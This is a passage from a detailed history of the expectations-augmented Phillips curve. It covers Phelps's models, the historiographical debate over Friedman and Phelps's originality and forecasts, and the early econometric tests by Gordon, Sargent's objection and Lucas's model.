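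The solution depends on the discount rate. In the eight-year example, a government that counts all years equally gains eight point-years and later loses eight, so it has no reason to start the boom. A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values the gain at about 6.5 point-years and the later loss at about 4.4, so it might well think the boom worthwhile if it does not mind the inflation much. If it never intends to reverse the inflation, it has to weigh the 6.5 point-years against the harm from permanently higher inflation. With no discounting, even a small yearly harm outweighs any temporary gain because it never ends.

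In Phelps's general case, a government that does not discount the future should aim for inflation so low that people have no reason to economise on cash, which might mean falling prices. If expected inflation starts above that rate, unemployment should start above $u^*$ and move back towards it as expected inflation comes down. If expected inflation starts below that rate, the problem has no solution. The government can run what Phelps called a "binge" of low unemployment, but for any binge there is a slower one that is better. With a positive discount rate, the best long-run inflation rate is higher, and it rises with the discount rate. If expected inflation is below this best rate, unemployment should be below $u^*$ for a while. But if people expect 2 per cent and the best long-run rate is 1 per cent, unemployment should be above $u^*$ now, even when a government thinking only of this year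 would want lower unemployment. Unemployment returns to $u^*$ in every case.

The older method of picking a point on the curve leads to the same policy as discounting the future at an infinitely high rate. Phelps concluded that people who favoured running the economy at high pressure were implicitly giving little weight to the future. Part of the argument about unemployment is therefore about values, since someone who accepts every equation in the model can still want a boom, knowing the harm it will do later.

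Phelps took the mathematics from growth theory, his earlier field, which asks how much a society should consume now and how much it should save for later. He pointed out that expected deflation in his model corresponds to capital in that problem. A government that accepts more unemployment today is like a society that saves, but it builds up lower expected inflation instead of capital.

Friedman had asked what a central bank can do, and advised against aiming at any unemployment rate because nobody knows the natural one. Phelps asked what a government should do if it knew $u^*$ and could set employment exactly. His model therefore leaves out Friedman's main reason for caution, along with random shocks and foreign trade. Phelps assigned control of employment to fiscal policy, with taxes controlling consumption while the central bank kept investment on its course. He acknowledged the model's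 limits and wrote that it would be "premature" to base policy on it. He thought that inflation ought to depend on the change in employment as well as its level, and that a country with a fixed exchange rate would have to consider its balance of payments.

### Wages, quits and vacancies

Phelps took the function $f$ as given in his 1967 article, and admitted that it was more open to criticism than adding expected inflation to it. He supplied an explanation for it the following year in *Money-Wage Dynamics and Labor-Market Equilibrium* (Phelps 1968), which described a labour market in which firms set wages without knowing what other firms are paying. People looking for work and firms with vacancies meet by chance, at a rate that depends on how many there are of each. There are therefore unemployed workers and unfilled jobs at the same time.

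Hiring and training are expensive, so a firm cares about how many of its workers leave. It expects to lose fewer workers and attract more if it pays more than other firms. The pay advantage it wants to offer is larger when unemployment is low, because workers quit more readily when jobs are easy to find. A firm that wants to expand quickly also has to offer more.

Aghion, Frydman and colleagues (2001), in *Edmund S. Phelps and Modern Macroeconomics*, give the resulting wage equation, which can be written as

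$$\log w = \log w^e + \log \psi(U, \dot N)$$

where $w$ is the average money wage, $w^e$ is the average wage that firms expect, $U$ is the unemployment rate and $\dot N$ is the speed at which employment is growing. The function $\psi$ is the ratio between what firms choose to pay and what they think others are paying. It falls as unemployment rises. (Aghion and colleagues have it fall with faster hiring too, but by the argument above it should rise, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it that way.)

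Firms cannot all pay more than the average. Suppose that at 4 per cent unemployment each firm wants to pay 1 per cent more than the others, and expects them to raise wages by 3 per cent. They all raise wages by 4 per cent, so none gets ahead. Next year they expect the others to give 4 per cent, so they give 5. Wage growth keeps rising for as long as unemployment stays that low, which Aghion and colleagues call a "wage-wage" spiral. The spiral stops only at the equilibrium unemployment rate, where $\psi$ equals one because the average firm is content to pay what it expects others to pay. This is why $f$ is zero at that rate.

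The equilibrium unemployment rate has to be above zero, since with no unemployment workers could leave at any moment and firms would keep trying to outbid one another. In the model, unemployment helps keep workers from quitting. Anything that makes workers more willing to quit, or more costly to replace, should raise the equilibrium rate.

In his 1968 paper, Phelps assumed that each firm reviews its wages once a year, with the reviews spread evenly over the year. Most wages therefore stay fixed for a time after a change in monetary policy, which limits how far wage inflation can jump. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that he also made an exception for very low inflation. When average wages are hardly rising, firms that are doing badly can lower their relative wage only by cutting money wages, which workers strongly resist. A fall in expected wage growth may then not lower actual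 wage growth one for one, and the long-run curve could slope downwards at very low inflation. Phelps therefore had doubts about the coefficient of one at the inflation rates America had in the early 1960s.

### The island parable

Phelps (1970) is an extended version of the wage paper. It appeared in *Microeconomic Foundations of Employment and Inflation Theory*, a collection Phelps edited that economists came to call the "Phelps volume". The book was about how firms and workers behave when they have to act before they know what everyone else is doing. Its best-known device is a parable about islands, which Phelps had first used in a 1969 article.

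In the parable an economy consists of many islands, each with its own labour market. People know the wages and prices on their own island. A worker has to give up a day's work and travel to another island to learn the wages there.

Suppose the central bank speeds up money growth, and spending rises by 3 per cent on every island. If everyone knew this, wages and prices could rise by 3 per cent everywhere and nothing else would change. But islanders see only that business is good on their own island. A worker whose wage has risen by 2 per cent may think the island has become a better place to work than its neighbours, and will be less inclined to spend days looking for work elsewhere. More people are at work, and unemployment falls. When workers learn that wages have risen on all the islands, they go back to searching as much as before.

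When spending falls, the same mistake raises unemployment. Workers turn down a lower wage because they think they can earn more on the next island, and are out of work while they find out that they cannot.

The parable explains how a change in money alone can affect employment among people who care only about real wages. Aghion and colleagues stress that this happens even if firms can change wages and prices at any moment, although Phelps also said that in practice firms often review them only every quarter or every year. The result is a short-run Phillips curve but no long-run one, because the effect lasts only until workers learn about wages on other islands. How long that takes is an empirical question that can't be settled with the parable. Real workers can read a national price index, so their ignorance of wages elsewhere seems unlikely to last for years unless firms are also slow to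 review wages. Robert Lucas later added rational expectations to the same setting and found that unexpected changes in money still affected employment for a time.

### How Phelps's premises differ from Friedman's

Friedman and Phelps disagreed about why a boom lowers unemployment. In Friedman's Nobel lecture, inflation rises unexpectedly, and unemployment then falls because workers mistake their raises for gains in purchasing power. In Phelps's wage model, higher demand first lowers unemployment, which leads firms to try to outpay each other, and wages rise more than anyone expected. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two accounts. It adds that Phelps's account has had more influence on later models, arguably because its assumptions are more realistic.

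The two accounts also differ on why people are out of work at the natural rate. If wages always move to balance supply and demand, those people are between jobs or do not want to work at the going wage. In Phelps's model, wages do not clear the market, so some people would take a job at the going wage but cannot get one. Both economists thought demand policy could not permanently help the people out of work, but in Phelps's model alone, their unemployment is a waste that a temporary boom reduces.

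Real wages offer a way to tell the accounts apart. Friedman's requires real wages to fall in a boom, since cheaper labour leads firms to hire. Real wages need not fall if firms hold their prices down. In a 1970 model that Phelps built with Sidney Winter, customers are slow to learn what other shops charge, and a firm that raises its price keeps most of them for a while but eventually loses them all. Firms may therefore let their profit margins shrink in a boom, so employment and real wages can rise together.

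Despite these differences, Friedman and Phelps both concluded that the trade-off is temporary. Their agreement supports the conclusion, but less than it seems to, because they shared the assumptions behind it. Both assumed that a single natural rate exists, that monetary policy does not alter it, and that people eventually build all of expected inflation into wages and prices. These assumptions imply a vertical long-run curve under either account of the labour market, and neither man had tested them.

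## Whether the argument was new and whether it was a forecast

In the standard account, economists of the 1960s believed the Phillips curve offered a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, Friedman and Phelps predicted that the trade-off would disappear if governments tried to use it, and in the 1970s it did. The economist N. Gregory Mankiw wrote in 1990 of their "famous prediction" and thought later events had proved it correct. Forder quotes him in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, along with a textbook in which Charles Jones calls the argument "a remarkable triumph of economic reasoning". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) credits Friedman with a "famous forecast" that attempts to exploit the curve would fail.

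The story that Friedman and Phelps predicted the breakdown of the Phillips curve mixes up three claims. The first is that nobody had made the argument before. The second is a conditional prediction that inflation will keep rising if a government holds unemployment below the natural rate. The third, and boldest, is a forecast that inflation and unemployment were going to rise together in the years ahead. Mankiw's wording is conditional, since he wrote that the relation would break down "if policy makers tried to exploit it". Forder notes that other writers credit Friedman with foreseeing the inflation of the 1970s outright.

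Forder (2019), in *Nine views of the Phillips curve*, rejects nearly all of the standard account, which he calls "the Phillips curve myth". He contends that practically nobody in the 1960s thought inflation could lower unemployment for long, and that the argument about expectations was commonplace well before 1968. He has also argued that Friedman was not forecasting anything, and that economists put the standard account together only in the mid-1970s.

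### Belief in a lasting trade-off

For a 2014 book, Forder examined every statistical Phillips curve published in full in the English-language academic literature before 1968. He reports that economists almost never treated one as a menu for policy.

He blames part of the confusion on the name, which economists used in at least eight senses. Guy Routh first used "Phillips curve" in print in 1959, to mock the idea that one relation could hold for a century. After the creeping inflation of the mid-1950s, many American researchers used the curve to ask whether full employment and stable prices were compatible, and they treated a conflict between the two goals as a problem to remove. Others used the name for any equation that explained wage growth. Later surveys applied it to Edwin Kuh's 1967 study, which Kuh had offered as an alternative to the Phillips curve.

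Forder finds some exceptions. The economist Sumner Slichter openly favoured inflation in the 1950s, and in 1962 Grant Reuber calculated the best rate of inflation for Canada. Others wanted some inflation for reasons that Friedman's argument doesn't affect. William Vickrey, for example, thought steady mild inflation would make monetary policy more effective, and his scheme worked only if everyone anticipated it. In *Friedman's Nobel Lecture and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2010), Forder therefore claims only that very few economists advocated inflation on grounds that Friedman's theory would undermine.

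The economic historian Phil Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth" of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, thinks this is too generous to Samuelson. In December 1961 Samuelson explained the curve to a congressional committee, gave it a copy of the 1960 paper and urged expansionary policy together with job training. In 1965 he and Solow republished part of their work under the title "Our menu of policy choices". Solow recalled in 1978 that when they first looked at the diagrams, Samuelson asked whether the relation looked reversible, meaning that the economy could move back and forth along it, and that both were inclined to think it did.

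Some of this evidence is weak. Solow was remembering a conversation from about twenty years earlier, and an economy might move back and forth along a curve without being able to stay at one end of it. Samuelson advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson to aim for full employment and to deal with any price rises by other means, such as enforcing antitrust law. That is not a proposal for permanent inflation, and Magness grants that Samuelson did not regard inflation as a tolerable policy in itself.

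Samuelson's remarks in a 1967 debate are harder to explain away. He said, "Macroeconomic policy can determine where you are on the Phillips curve," and added that it could not rescue a country with a bad "short- or long-run curve". On a vertical long-run curve, policy determines only the rate of inflation, so Samuelson seems to have had a sloping one in mind.

Samuelson held to the idea of a Phillips curve trade-off for some years. In *News-Magazine Monetarism* (2002), Edward Nelson, an economist who has worked at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve, compared the columns that Friedman and Samuelson wrote for *Newsweek*. In July 1969 Samuelson wrote that inflation since 1965 had confirmed his 1960 belief in a Phillips curve. In October 1970 he called the trade-off a "cruel dilemma" for any administration. By March 1973 he was conceding that economists had learned about stagflation,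 the combination of rising prices and a weak economy. "Dilemma" fits Forder's reading as well as Nelson's, since people can face a dilemma without thinking that either option will last. But Samuelson's claim that four years of rising inflation had confirmed the curve does not fit Friedman's account of it.

Phelps's complaint that economists usually picked a point on a fixed curve is useful evidence on whether the argument was new, because he made it without the benefit of hindsight. Friedman also told his audience in December 1967 that his point about employment went "more against the grain of current thinking" than his point about interest rates.

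The standard account exaggerates, since Forder found that hardly anyone proposed permanent inflation as a cure for unemployment. But some leading economists did think policymakers could use demand policy to choose a point on the curve, and they gave little weight to the chance that doing so would shift the curve.

### Earlier statements of the argument

Forder has a stronger case that Friedman and Phelps were not the first to make the argument. *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique* (Forder, 2008) quotes more than a dozen earlier versions of the claim that people adjust to inflation and so cancel its benefits.

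Two of the earlier warnings came from discussants at the session where Samuelson and Solow presented their paper. Lester Chandler feared that merely announcing a low target for unemployment would shift the curve, because unions would ask for more and employers would resist less. Abba Lerner said that inflation would have to run "faster and faster" to keep output in the same place. His remedy, possibly a joke, was to let inflation run until it did more harm than good, reform the currency and start again.

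Gottfried Haberler came closest to the full argument, also in 1960. As creeping inflation continues, he wrote, more people expect it, and unions ask for larger raises to secure a real gain. If the central bank then keeps inflation from speeding up, he argued, it causes as much unemployment as it would have by stopping inflation at the outset. Inflation could keep working only if unions and everybody else could be "fooled indefinitely" into mistaking higher money incomes for higher real ones. In 1963 Martin Bronfenbrenner drew a family of Phillips curves, with a higher curve for a more inflationary policy, and Phelps drew much the same diagram in 1968.

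The idea had also spread well beyond economic theorists. *The Journal of Commerce* said in a 1957 editorial that inflation stops raising employment once wages start to follow prices. The next year the Committee for Economic Development, a body of 150 businessmen and educators, warned that creeping inflation would speed up. The British economist Dennis Robertson had written as early as 1922 that rising prices stimulate business partly through illusion, because workers accept a lower real reward than they intended.

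Another early source may have been Phillips himself. Friedman told the historian Robert Leeson that Phillips had suggested "this approach to macroeconomics" to him in 1952. Forder is not sure whether Friedman meant the whole argument or only the formula for adaptive expectations that Cagan later used.

Friedman had also been making the argument for years. Forder has collected his statements:

- In 1949, answering a critic, he asked whether inflation would not have to become cumulative to remain a "solution" to unemployment.
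- In 1958 he told a congressional committee that once people recognise that prices are rising, wage contracts, union demands and interest rates all adjust. To keep the benefits, inflation would have to accelerate, with no stopping place short of runaway inflation.
- In 1962 he published an exercise for students, asking them to explain why price theory gives no reason to expect a systematic long-term relation between unemployment and the growth of money wages.
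- In *Inflation: Causes and Consequences* (1963) he wrote that if a government announced inflation of 3 per cent a year, everybody would adjust. It would then need perhaps 6 per cent to have any effect, and later more still.

Friedman had already made the general argument before the 1966 comments to which historians sometimes trace it. Those comments appeared in a volume on the wage guideposts, the government's informal limits on pay and price increases. Nelson cites Friedman's work of 1958 and 1966 together for the claim that the benefits of inflation wear off once people expect it. In 1966 Friedman restated this claim in general terms and did not make a forecast.

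Nelson agrees with Forder about this history, and his *Seven Fallacies Concerning Milton Friedman's "The Role of Monetary Policy"* (2018) lists as its first fallacy the belief that the address was Friedman's first public statement of the natural-rate hypothesis. But the two draw different conclusions from the record. Because Friedman kept asserting the point without arguing for it, Forder infers that he thought it routine. That may be right about the 1958 testimony, where Friedman introduced the point with "it is argued that". But Friedman made the same argument eight or nine times in eighteen years, which may also mean he thought his audience hadn't accepted it.

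Forder's quotations show that economists had made the argument before Friedman and Phelps. They are weaker evidence of how many economists believed it, because he was looking for people who had made it. He also points out that most statistical studies of wages in the 1960s included a term for price changes, so the economists who ran them can't have thought that workers ignored prices. He is right, but a coefficient below one on that term would still have left a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

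### What Friedman and Phelps added

Nelson also lists as a fallacy the belief that Samuelson and Solow had already presented the Friedman–Phelps curve in 1960, and he is right that they had not. They named expectations as one thing that might shift their curve, but they did not say that expected inflation raises actual inflation point for point, and they did not propose an unemployment rate to which the economy must return. In passages reproduced by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Nelson also describes them as advocating a permanent trade-off. That goes too far, since they had warned that the trade-off they described applied only to the next few years.

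Most of the earlier statements share these gaps. Lerner and Chandler saw that inflation would speed up or that the curve would move, but neither described an equilibrium rate of unemployment that policy cannot change. Forder replies that economists normally assumed a single equilibrium in the labour market before Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, so Friedman was reviving an old idea under a new name.

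Forder thinks later confusion came from failing to separate the idea that people learn to expect inflation from the idea that inflation is steady at only one unemployment rate. Friedman's Keynesian opponents could have accepted the first and denied the second. Instead, Forder argues, they unwisely objected to the first, which made it look as though they had never thought of it. In his 2019 paper he goes further and suggests that Friedman and Phelps's main effect was to make economists doubt an argument they had previously accepted.

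Phelps has a better claim to originality than Friedman because he added a mathematical model. According to Forder, Phelps more or less acknowledged when he presented his version that the expectations argument was already familiar. Haberler's paragraph contains the same economics, but not in a form that anyone could have estimated.

### How the address became famous

Forder and Sømme's *Explaining the fame of Friedman's Presidential Address* (2019) finds that the literature did not present the address as original until about five years after it appeared, and that its reputation as revolutionary then spread suddenly. They attribute the change to confusion over terms, a shift in what theorists cared about, and two debates of the 1970s. Forder dates the story's arrival in textbooks to almost exactly 1978.

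Friedman made little of the address at first. He reprinted it in 1969 as the fifth of thirteen chapters in a book, and described it in the introduction as a paper about policy. By November 1971 other economists had reported that the American Phillips curve was breaking down, but when Friedman discussed the curve in a lecture that month, he did not mention having predicted this. Forder finds no such claim before 1975, when Friedman wrote that he had argued seven years earlier that the long-run curve was vertical. By 1987 Friedman was writing that stagflation had "quickly confirmed this analysis".

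Forder takes the silence as conclusive evidence that Friedman had not meant the Phillips curve to be his main point. The address does end with a case for steady money growth, and Dimand (2018), in *Dueling Presidential Addresses*, also reads it as an argument for policy rules over discretion. But Friedman did repeat the address's argument about inflation and employment in 1969, when Time's *The Rising Risk of Recession* quoted him on the belief that stable prices conflict with full employment. He called it a "half-truth", of the kind that gets "widely accepted". He said the goals conflict only for brief periods, while an economy is moving from one inflation rate to another, and are compatible over five, ten or twenty years. He was presenting this argument as a correction to common opinion.

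Economists also had more reason to take an interest in an argument about persistent inflation once inflation had persisted, which helps explain the delay in recognition. That delay is evidence against the idea that Friedman stunned the profession in 1967, but he had plainly made the claim by then.

### Conditional prediction and forecast

Friedman's passage on unemployment begins "Let us assume". He did not say that the Federal Reserve was holding unemployment below the natural rate. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* also points out that he gave equal weight to the opposite case, an unemployment target that is too high. In the July 1967 draft, Friedman wrote that he did not think the United States would adopt such a policy.

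Forder also sees significance in Friedman's switch from the official unemployment target of 4 per cent to 3 per cent in the final text, which moved the example away from actual policy. The switch is suggestive, but there are other possible reasons for it: 3 per cent was also the low-unemployment point on Samuelson and Solow's menu, and a lower figure is more likely to be below the natural rate, whatever that rate is.

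To turn the argument into a forecast, Friedman would have needed to say roughly where the natural rate was, what policy the government would follow, and how soon people would adjust. He said he did not know the natural rate, and he guessed only that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. Nelson calls it a fallacy to read this as twenty years of low unemployment, because he thinks most of the effect falls within the first two to five years. That reading makes the claim easier to test, but it still includes no dates. Phelps did not predict what would happen in the 1970s either.

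The address contains one warning about the near future. Friedman said that since the end of 1966 the money supply had been growing faster than "can long be maintained without appreciable inflation". Inflation rose by about 3.5 percentage points between the first half of 1967 and the end of the decade. But with unemployment at 3.8 per cent, someone who accepted the ordinary Phillips curve could also have expected higher inflation, so the warning's accuracy is not evidence for Friedman's theory over the one he was criticising.

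Friedman's *Newsweek* column of 17 October 1966, "An Inflationary Recession", is a better candidate for a forecast. Applying the theory to the American economy, he argued that faster money growth had raised output from 1961 to 1965 because people expected stable prices, and that prices had then stimulated business by rising faster than people anticipated. Only still faster inflation could keep such an expansion going. The Federal Reserve had avoided that by cutting money growth since April, too sharply in Friedman's view. He had reasoned similarly in an October 1965 memorandum to the Federal Reserve. Nelson (2007), in *Milton Friedman and U.S. Monetary History*, reports that in the memorandum Friedman credited the austerity of the late 1950s with keeping expected inflation low, thought expectations of inflation were now returning, and advised a moderate reduction in money growth.

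The column's title combines inflation and recession, which people later thought could not happen together. Over the following weeks, Friedman explicitly predicted a recession, but it did not happen. The table compares this forecast with later ones, including those that Nelson (2024) lists from 1976 and 1977.

| Date | Friedman's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | Recession within two or three months | Growth slowed sharply, but there was no official recession |
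| August 1969 | Inflation will start to fall by the end of the year | In June 1970 he admitted that the fall was late |
| December 1976 | Inflation will reach its low point around February 1977 | The low came in December 1976, at 4.8 per cent |
| October 1977 | Inflation of 7 to 10 per cent in 1978 | 7.6 per cent on the yearly average |
| October 1977 | Double-digit inflation again in 1979 or 1980 | It returned in 1979 |

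Inflation also fell back below 3 per cent in early 1967, which did not fit an inflationary recession. Friedman and Anna Schwartz later classed 1966–67 as a contraction in their dating of business cycles, though output had not fallen. The miss in 1969 led Friedman to re-examine the post-war data. He had assumed that output and inflation respond to money at the same time, but now found that inflation lags behind money growth by 11 to 31 months.

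Friedman's forecasts of 1977 were very good, and the one for 1978 was bolder than the consensus of 6 per cent. They are real forecasts, with dates and numbers, unlike anything in the 1967 address. But as Nelson explains, Friedman based his inflation forecasts mainly on past money growth. He did not need an estimate of the natural rate to make them. Their success supports his view that money drives inflation, which could be true even if lasting inflation did raise employment somewhat for good.

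## The early statistical tests and the turn to rational expectations

Neither Friedman nor Phelps had measured how much of expected inflation passes into wages and prices. If the share is below one, there is a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Robert Solow and James Tobin published the first tests in 1968, and Robert Gordon followed in 1970. All three estimated that the share was below one, and Hall and Sargent recall that they took Friedman to be only partly right.

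### Testing for a coefficient of one

The tests used a version of Phelps's equation that a researcher can fit to data:

$$\pi_t = a + b\,\pi^e_t - c\,u_t$$

Here $b$ is the share of expected inflation that passes into actual inflation, $c$ measures the effect of unemployment, and $a$ is a constant. Some researchers instead put wage growth on the left side of the equation and used a second equation to relate wages to prices.

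Since nobody had a good record of what workers and firms had expected, researchers assumed that people forecast inflation by averaging past inflation:

$$\pi^e_t = v_1\pi_{t-1} + v_2\pi_{t-2} + v_3\pi_{t-3} + \dots$$

They made the weights $v$ add up to one. Mulvey and Trevithick show in *The Expectations Hypothesis and the Theory of Inflation* that adaptive expectations imply such weights. If people correct half of each forecasting error, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The assumption looks harmless, because it only means that people who have seen 5 per cent inflation for many years expect 5 per cent.

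*Robert J. Gordon and the introduction of the natural rate hypothesis* (Goutsmedt and Rubin, 2018) reports that Solow estimated $b$ at 0.4. He concluded that a long-run trade-off existed, but on worse terms than the short-run one. At that value, lower unemployment eventually adds about 1.7 times as much to inflation as it does at first.

Gordon (1970), in *The Recent Acceleration of Inflation and Its Lessons for the Future*, tested the accelerationist prediction on quarterly American data for 1951 to 1969. His wage equation related wage growth, after allowing for normal productivity growth, to the tightness of the labour market, expected inflation in consumer prices, output growth, and changes in the social security tax. His measure of tightness also counted shorter working hours and people who leave the labour force when jobs are scarce. He estimated the weights on past inflation from how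 long-term interest rates had responded to it, since lenders also care about future prices. About 70 per cent of the weight fell on the latest year, and the rest on the two years before.

The coefficient on expected inflation was 0.45. In a second equation, a 1 per cent rise in wages eventually raised prices by 0.95 per cent. With these estimates, the wage-price spiral dies out. If a boom adds one point to wage growth, prices grow about 0.95 points faster, which adds 0.43 points to wage growth in the next round, then 0.18, then 0.08. Wage growth ends up about 1.75 points higher in total. If both coefficients were one, every round would be as large as the first, and inflation would keep rising for as long as the boom lasted.

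Gordon worked out the steady inflation rate that would go with each unemployment rate:

| Unemployment rate | Steady inflation |
|---|---|
| 3.8% | About 3.7% |
| 4.8% | Just under 2.5% |
| 6.0% | About 1.1% |
| 6.8% | 0% |

Gordon wrote that low unemployment would bring "a higher but ultimately stable rate of inflation", which implied a lasting trade-off that Friedman had said could not exist. Solow commented that the accelerationist idea "gets essentially no support from the data". Mulvey and Trevithick reviewed the econometric work and also concluded that the claim of no long-run trade-off "cannot be maintained".

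The estimate of 0.45 is about six standard errors below one, which would be decisive if the standard error were reliable. (A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.) But Gordon had measured every variable as a change over four quarters, so neighbouring observations shared three quarters of data, and the equation's errors were strongly correlated. Such correlation makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Gordon had tried shorter intervals and thought they made no difference to his conclusions. But two years later he criticised a rival equation with the same design, writing that the correlation seriously biased both its coefficient and its apparent precision.

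Gordon also made a simpler argument against the accelerationist view. He thought it implied that inflation should have risen in 1967 and early 1968, when unemployment on his broad measure held steady at about 5 per cent, but inflation eased. Goutsmedt and Rubin point out that this follows only if the natural rate on that measure was above 5 per cent, which Gordon had not shown. The easing was also brief, as consumer prices rose by 2.8 per cent over 1967, 4.7 per cent over 1968 and 5.8 per cent over 1969.

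### The estimates rise with inflation

The coefficient mattered for policy. President Nixon's advisers planned to let unemployment rise for a year or two, bring inflation down, and then return to 3.8 per cent unemployment. In Friedman's theory, inflation could stay lower afterwards, because people would have come to expect less of it. Gordon's equations predicted that inflation would fall from 4.8 per cent in late 1969 to 3.0 per cent by mid-1971, but would go back up as soon as unemployment came down.

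Unemployment rose in 1970, but inflation hardly changed. Gordon (1971) reported that by the last quarter, the equations underpredicted inflation by 2 percentage points. His new estimate of the coefficient was 0.6, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.9. He still rejected the natural-rate hypothesis, though by a smaller margin than before.

Gordon (1972), in *Wage-Price Controls and the Shifting Phillips Curve*, then tested how much the estimate depended on the years he included. He fixed the coefficient at values from 0 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, and compared how well each version fitted. With data from 1954 to 1966, the best value was 0.4. With data up to 1970, it was almost 0.8, and anything from 0.4 to 1.0 was statistically acceptable. He argued that inflation had varied too little before 1966 to reveal its full effect on wages. Phelps had given much the same reason in 1967 for distrusting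 fitted Phillips curves.

The data also fit a different explanation of wage growth in the late 1960s. George Perry, another economist working on wage equations, had argued that the labour market itself had changed. Young people and women, who had higher unemployment rates than men of prime working age, made up more of the labour force. The same overall unemployment rate therefore meant a tighter market for prime-age men, and faster wage growth. Perry's measure of this change rose through the 1960s along with inflation, so it was hard to separate their effects in a regression. His measure was highly significant when Gordon set the inflation coefficient at 0.4, but had almost no effect when Gordon set it at 1.0.

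Gordon also tried a compromise in which the coefficient rises with expected inflation. In one version it is 0.5 when people expect inflation of 3.5 per cent and reaches one at about 7 per cent. A trade-off exists at low inflation but disappears at high inflation, when people have more reason to protect themselves and to write price rises into their contracts. This version fitted the data slightly better than a fixed coefficient, but not significantly so.

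The compromise could also account for the 1930s. American unemployment stayed above 8.5 per cent for twelve years from 1930. The simple accelerationist argument implied that prices should have fallen faster and faster, but they did not. Gordon's variable coefficient was close to zero at such low inflation, so it did not imply accelerating deflation.

### Sargent's objection

In August 1971, Thomas Sargent published a note showing that a coefficient below one was not evidence against Friedman and Phelps. He objected to the assumption that the weights on past inflation add up to one. If inflation usually returns to its average after a rise, a sensible person who sees high inflation this year expects lower inflation next year.

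Suppose that inflation averages 2 per cent, and that 45 per cent of any departure from the average carries over into the next year. The best forecast is then

$$\pi^e_t = 2 + 0.45\,(\pi_{t-1} - 2)$$

Suppose also that Friedman and Phelps are right, so that expected inflation passes fully into actual inflation. As in the earlier example, the natural rate is 5 per cent, and each point of unemployment below it adds half a point to inflation. When unemployment is at 5 per cent, inflation simply equals what people expect:

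| Last year's inflation | What people expect | This year's inflation | What the researcher assumes people expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 4% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 6% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 6% |

The second and third columns are identical, so the true coefficient is one. The researcher, who can't see the second column, compares the third with the fourth. Actual inflation rises only 0.45 points with each extra point of supposed expectations, so that is the coefficient the regression gives.

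If people expect a fraction $\rho$ of last year's inflation to carry over, and a share $b$ of what they expect passes into actual inflation, then the coefficient on last year's inflation is $b\rho$. A coefficient of 0.45 could come from full pass-through with low persistence ($1 \times 0.45$), weak pass-through with full persistence ($0.45 \times 1$), or something in between ($0.6 \times 0.75$). The regression alone cannot distinguish these cases.

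The misreading also produces a trade-off that does not exist. The fitted equation in this example is

$$\pi_t = 1.1 + 0.45\,\pi_{t-1} + 0.5\,(5 - u_t)$$

If inflation is the same every year, this becomes

$$\pi = 2 + 0.91\,(5 - u)$$

A government would take this to mean that it could hold unemployment at 4 per cent permanently with 2.9 per cent inflation, or at 3 per cent with 3.8 per cent inflation.

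Suppose the government chooses the first option and holds unemployment at 4 per cent. In the first year people expect inflation of 2 per cent and get 2.5. If they keep to their old forecasting rule, they expect 2.2 per cent in the second year and get 2.7. Inflation settles at 2.9 per cent, as the equation predicted, but people go on expecting 2.4, so they underestimate it by half a point every year. Once they notice and start to expect 2.9 per cent, inflation rises to 3.4, and it keeps rising as long as unemployment stays at 4 per cent. The old forecasting rule was sensible only because earlier policy had kept bringing inflation back to 2 per cent.

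Sargent used an example from American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and usually kicks the ball away on the fourth when it is short of the ten yards. If the league cut the number of downs to three, a fan would immediately expect teams to kick on the third, although they had rarely done so in past games.

Sargent's objection had some basis in US data. Inflation before 1950 had shown little persistence, as Gordon accepts in his history of the curve, and Gordon's 1970 sample had some clear reversals in it. Consumer price inflation fell from 6.5 per cent over 1951 to 1.4 per cent over 1952, and from 3.1 per cent over 1957 to 1.9 per cent over 1958. Gordon later extended his data back to 1892 and found that the coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.40 for 1892–1929, 0.60 for 1929–53 and 1.06 for 1954–80. If Sargent was right, the sum should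 have risen in this way as inflation became more persistent. But Gordon's variable coefficient would also rise if people paid more attention to inflation once it was high, so the pattern does not show that the pass-through had been complete all along.

Sargent had removed the evidence against the hypothesis without supplying evidence for it, but he had also pointed to a better test. As Hall and Sargent note, a researcher can measure the persistence of inflation in a companion equation. An estimate of 0.45 from the wage equation then implies complete pass-through if persistence is 0.45, but only half if persistence is 0.9. The test also assumes that people know how persistent inflation is and forecast accordingly.

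### Lucas's economy of imperfectly informed producers

That assumption is an instance of rational expectations, a hypothesis John Muth had put forward in 1961. Expectations are rational in this sense if people make the best use of the available information, including what they know about how policy is set. People can still be wrong, but not in a way they could have predicted.

Robert Lucas put the hypothesis into a complete model of an economy in 1972. As in Phelps's islands, each producer sees the price of its own product but not prices elsewhere. When that price rises, demand may have grown for that product in particular, which makes it worth producing more. Or the central bank may have created more money than people expected, so that all prices are rising and the producer gains nothing by producing more.

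Producers cannot tell which has happened, but they know from experience how common each cause is. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of relative price changes and $\sigma^2$ the variance of surprises in the general price level. The best guess is that a fraction

$$\theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any unexpected price rise is relative. Suppose a producer's price rises by 4 per cent more than it expected. If the two variances are equal, it attributes 2 points to its own market and raises output accordingly. If general surprises have nine times the variance, it attributes only 0.4 points to its own market and hardly responds.

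When the central bank unexpectedly causes 4 per cent inflation, every producer makes the same mistake and output rises everywhere. An economist studying the data finds that inflation and output move together, as on a Phillips curve. But predictable money growth has no effect on output, because people have already allowed for it. To isolate this result, Lucas assumed that the government hands out new money in proportion to what each person already holds, so that predictable money growth only changes the units in which people count. Two such economies, with predictable money growth of 2 per cent and 10 per cent, have the same output and employment if they face the same surprises.

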